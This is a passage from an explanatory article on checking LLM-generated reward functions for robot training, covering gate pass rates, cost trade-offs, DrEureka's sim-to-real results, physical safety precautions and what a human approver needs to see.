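The formula assumes that writing a new candidate takes almost no resources and that training shows whether a reward was faulty. A gate that passes sound and faulty candidates at the same rate has no value, however strict it is. The table applies the formula to four invented cases, with resource use measured in full training runs.

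| Case | Highest cost worth paying per test |
|---|---|
| A faulty reward wastes one full run | 0.28 runs |
| Monitoring stops a faulty run after a quarter of its length | 0.07 runs |
| A faulty reward wastes one full run, but 95% of candidates are sound | 0.035 runs |
| A faulty reward does damage worth 100 runs | 28 runs |

One of Wang and colleagues' probe runs takes about 17% as much computation as a full run. At these pass rates, probing would save computation in the first and last cases but not in the other two. Fork tests on FrankaCabinet took roughly half as long per candidate as a full default run, if the hardware was comparable, so even a perfect gate built on them would save computation only if at least about half the candidates were faulty.

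A real checker can be much weaker than the hypothetical gate. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) discusses a study in which GPT-4 judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks. It rejected only one of the 55 valid plans but accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so about 59% of the accepted plans were valid, compared with 55% of all the plans. By the formula, the check is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 6% of the loss from an invalid plan.

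A developer can estimate the pass rates by running full training with a set of candidates, including those that fail the gate. Small sets give only rough estimates. If four of 20 faulty candidates pass, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%.

The rates can also change with a new task or language model, and if the gate blocks every candidate it rejects, nobody will find out which of them were sound. Samani and Atkeson recommend continuing to check a random sample. In the invented example, about 60 of the 380 candidates the gate rejected were sound. Training with a random tenth of the 380 in simulation should turn up about six of these.

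### From simulation to a physical robot

A policy that makes a robot fall over wastes only computing time in simulation, but on a physical robot it can burn out motors or hurt someone. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended Eureka to real robots, including a small four-legged one that had to walk at 2 metres per second. It added safety instructions to the prompt to keep the body steady, move the legs smoothly and keep the joints away from their limits. GPT-4 then set how widely the simulator varied friction, mass and other physical properties during training, so that the policy would also work on a real floor.

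The first policy from this process was tested in altered simulations to find the range of each property over which it still worked. GPT-4 then chose 16 sets of settings within those ranges, and each set was used to train a separate policy.

| Reward | Physics in the simulator | Average speed of the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, without safety instructions | Fixed | 0.00 m/s |
| DrEureka | Fixed | 1.21 m/s |
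| DrEureka | Varied within the tested ranges | 1.66 m/s |
| DrEureka | Varied without the tested ranges | 0.09 m/s |
| Human-designed | Human-designed variation | 1.32 m/s |

The first two rows suggest that the safety instructions made a large difference, though each row depends on one generated reward. The fourth row shows that approving a reward is not enough to approve a policy trained on it. It uses the same reward as the third row, yet 15 of its 16 policies moved in a jerky and dangerous way, and many immediately triggered the controller's motor protection.

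Ma and colleagues took further precautions when the robot learned to balance on a yoga ball. In the laboratory they strapped the robot loosely to a person, who could support it if it fell, and outdoors they limited its speed. They had no method for predicting which policies would work on the real robot, which they name as a limitation. In the walking and cube-turning tests they tried all 16 policies on the hardware.

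These precautions limit the damage from a bad policy whatever reward produced it. A gate cannot replace them, because even the invented gate accepts eight faulty rewards for every 54 sound ones. A second gate with the same pass rates would raise the share of accepted rewards that are sound from 87% to 97% if its errors were independent of the first gate's, but two checks that rely on the same simulator probably share many errors. For errors that matter even when rare, Samani and Atkeson recommend a separately verified mechanism, such as a filter on the robot's commands or a monitor that hands control to a safe backup.

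### What human approval adds

The best argument for human approval is that a person can object to behavior the metric doesn't measure, such as a robot throwing a package it should push. This argument is strongest just before a policy leaves simulation, when mistakes become more serious.

People also make mistakes, especially when they have too little information. In a study by Muslimani and colleagues, access to the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient raised practitioners' success rate at picking rewards that trained good policies by 41%. Practitioners also reported a lower workload with the coefficient, and 82% preferred to have it. An approver who sees only the code may therefore delay the process without adding much protection.

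Samani and Atkeson's rule is to hand a decision to a person when the expected improvement outweighs the cost and delay. Reviewing every candidate rarely meets that test. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the 62 candidates that pass the invented gate would take 15.5 hours and find at most eight faulty ones. Reviewing only the finalists takes far less time.

A person can also save time by approving the terms of a reward and a range for each weight, then letting the software tune the weights within those ranges. The software needs the person's approval to add a term or move a weight outside its range.

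### Choosing an arrangement

| Situation | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|
| Short simulated runs, mostly sound candidates and a trusted task metric | Use at once and track the metric |
| Several plausible candidates and frequent, informative scores | Automatic choice, with a separate policy for each candidate |
| Long runs, many faulty candidates and a gate with known pass rates | Automatic gate that can keep the existing reward |
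| Success too rare to compare candidates reliably | Abstain from switching and keep the reward closest to the task, if the learner can learn from it |
| A metric that leaves out safety or quality of movement | Automatic gate, then human review of the finalists |
| A physical robot | Automatic gate, human approval of the reward and the policy, and hardware limits |

For human approval to work, the approver should see:

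- the task description, the exact reward code, and the model and prompt that produced it
- the result of every check, including failed attempts and later repairs
- the score for each seed, next to the existing reward on the same seeds
- the pairs of episodes that the reward and a person rank in opposite orders
- videos of typical, worst and highest-reward episodes from several checkpoints, with force, acceleration and each reward component
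- the gate's pass rates for sound and faulty rewards, and the number of candidates behind them
- the checkpoint to return to, and the results that would stop training
- for a physical robot, the chosen policy, the range of simulated physics it trained on, the speed and force limits, and the name of the person who can cut the power.
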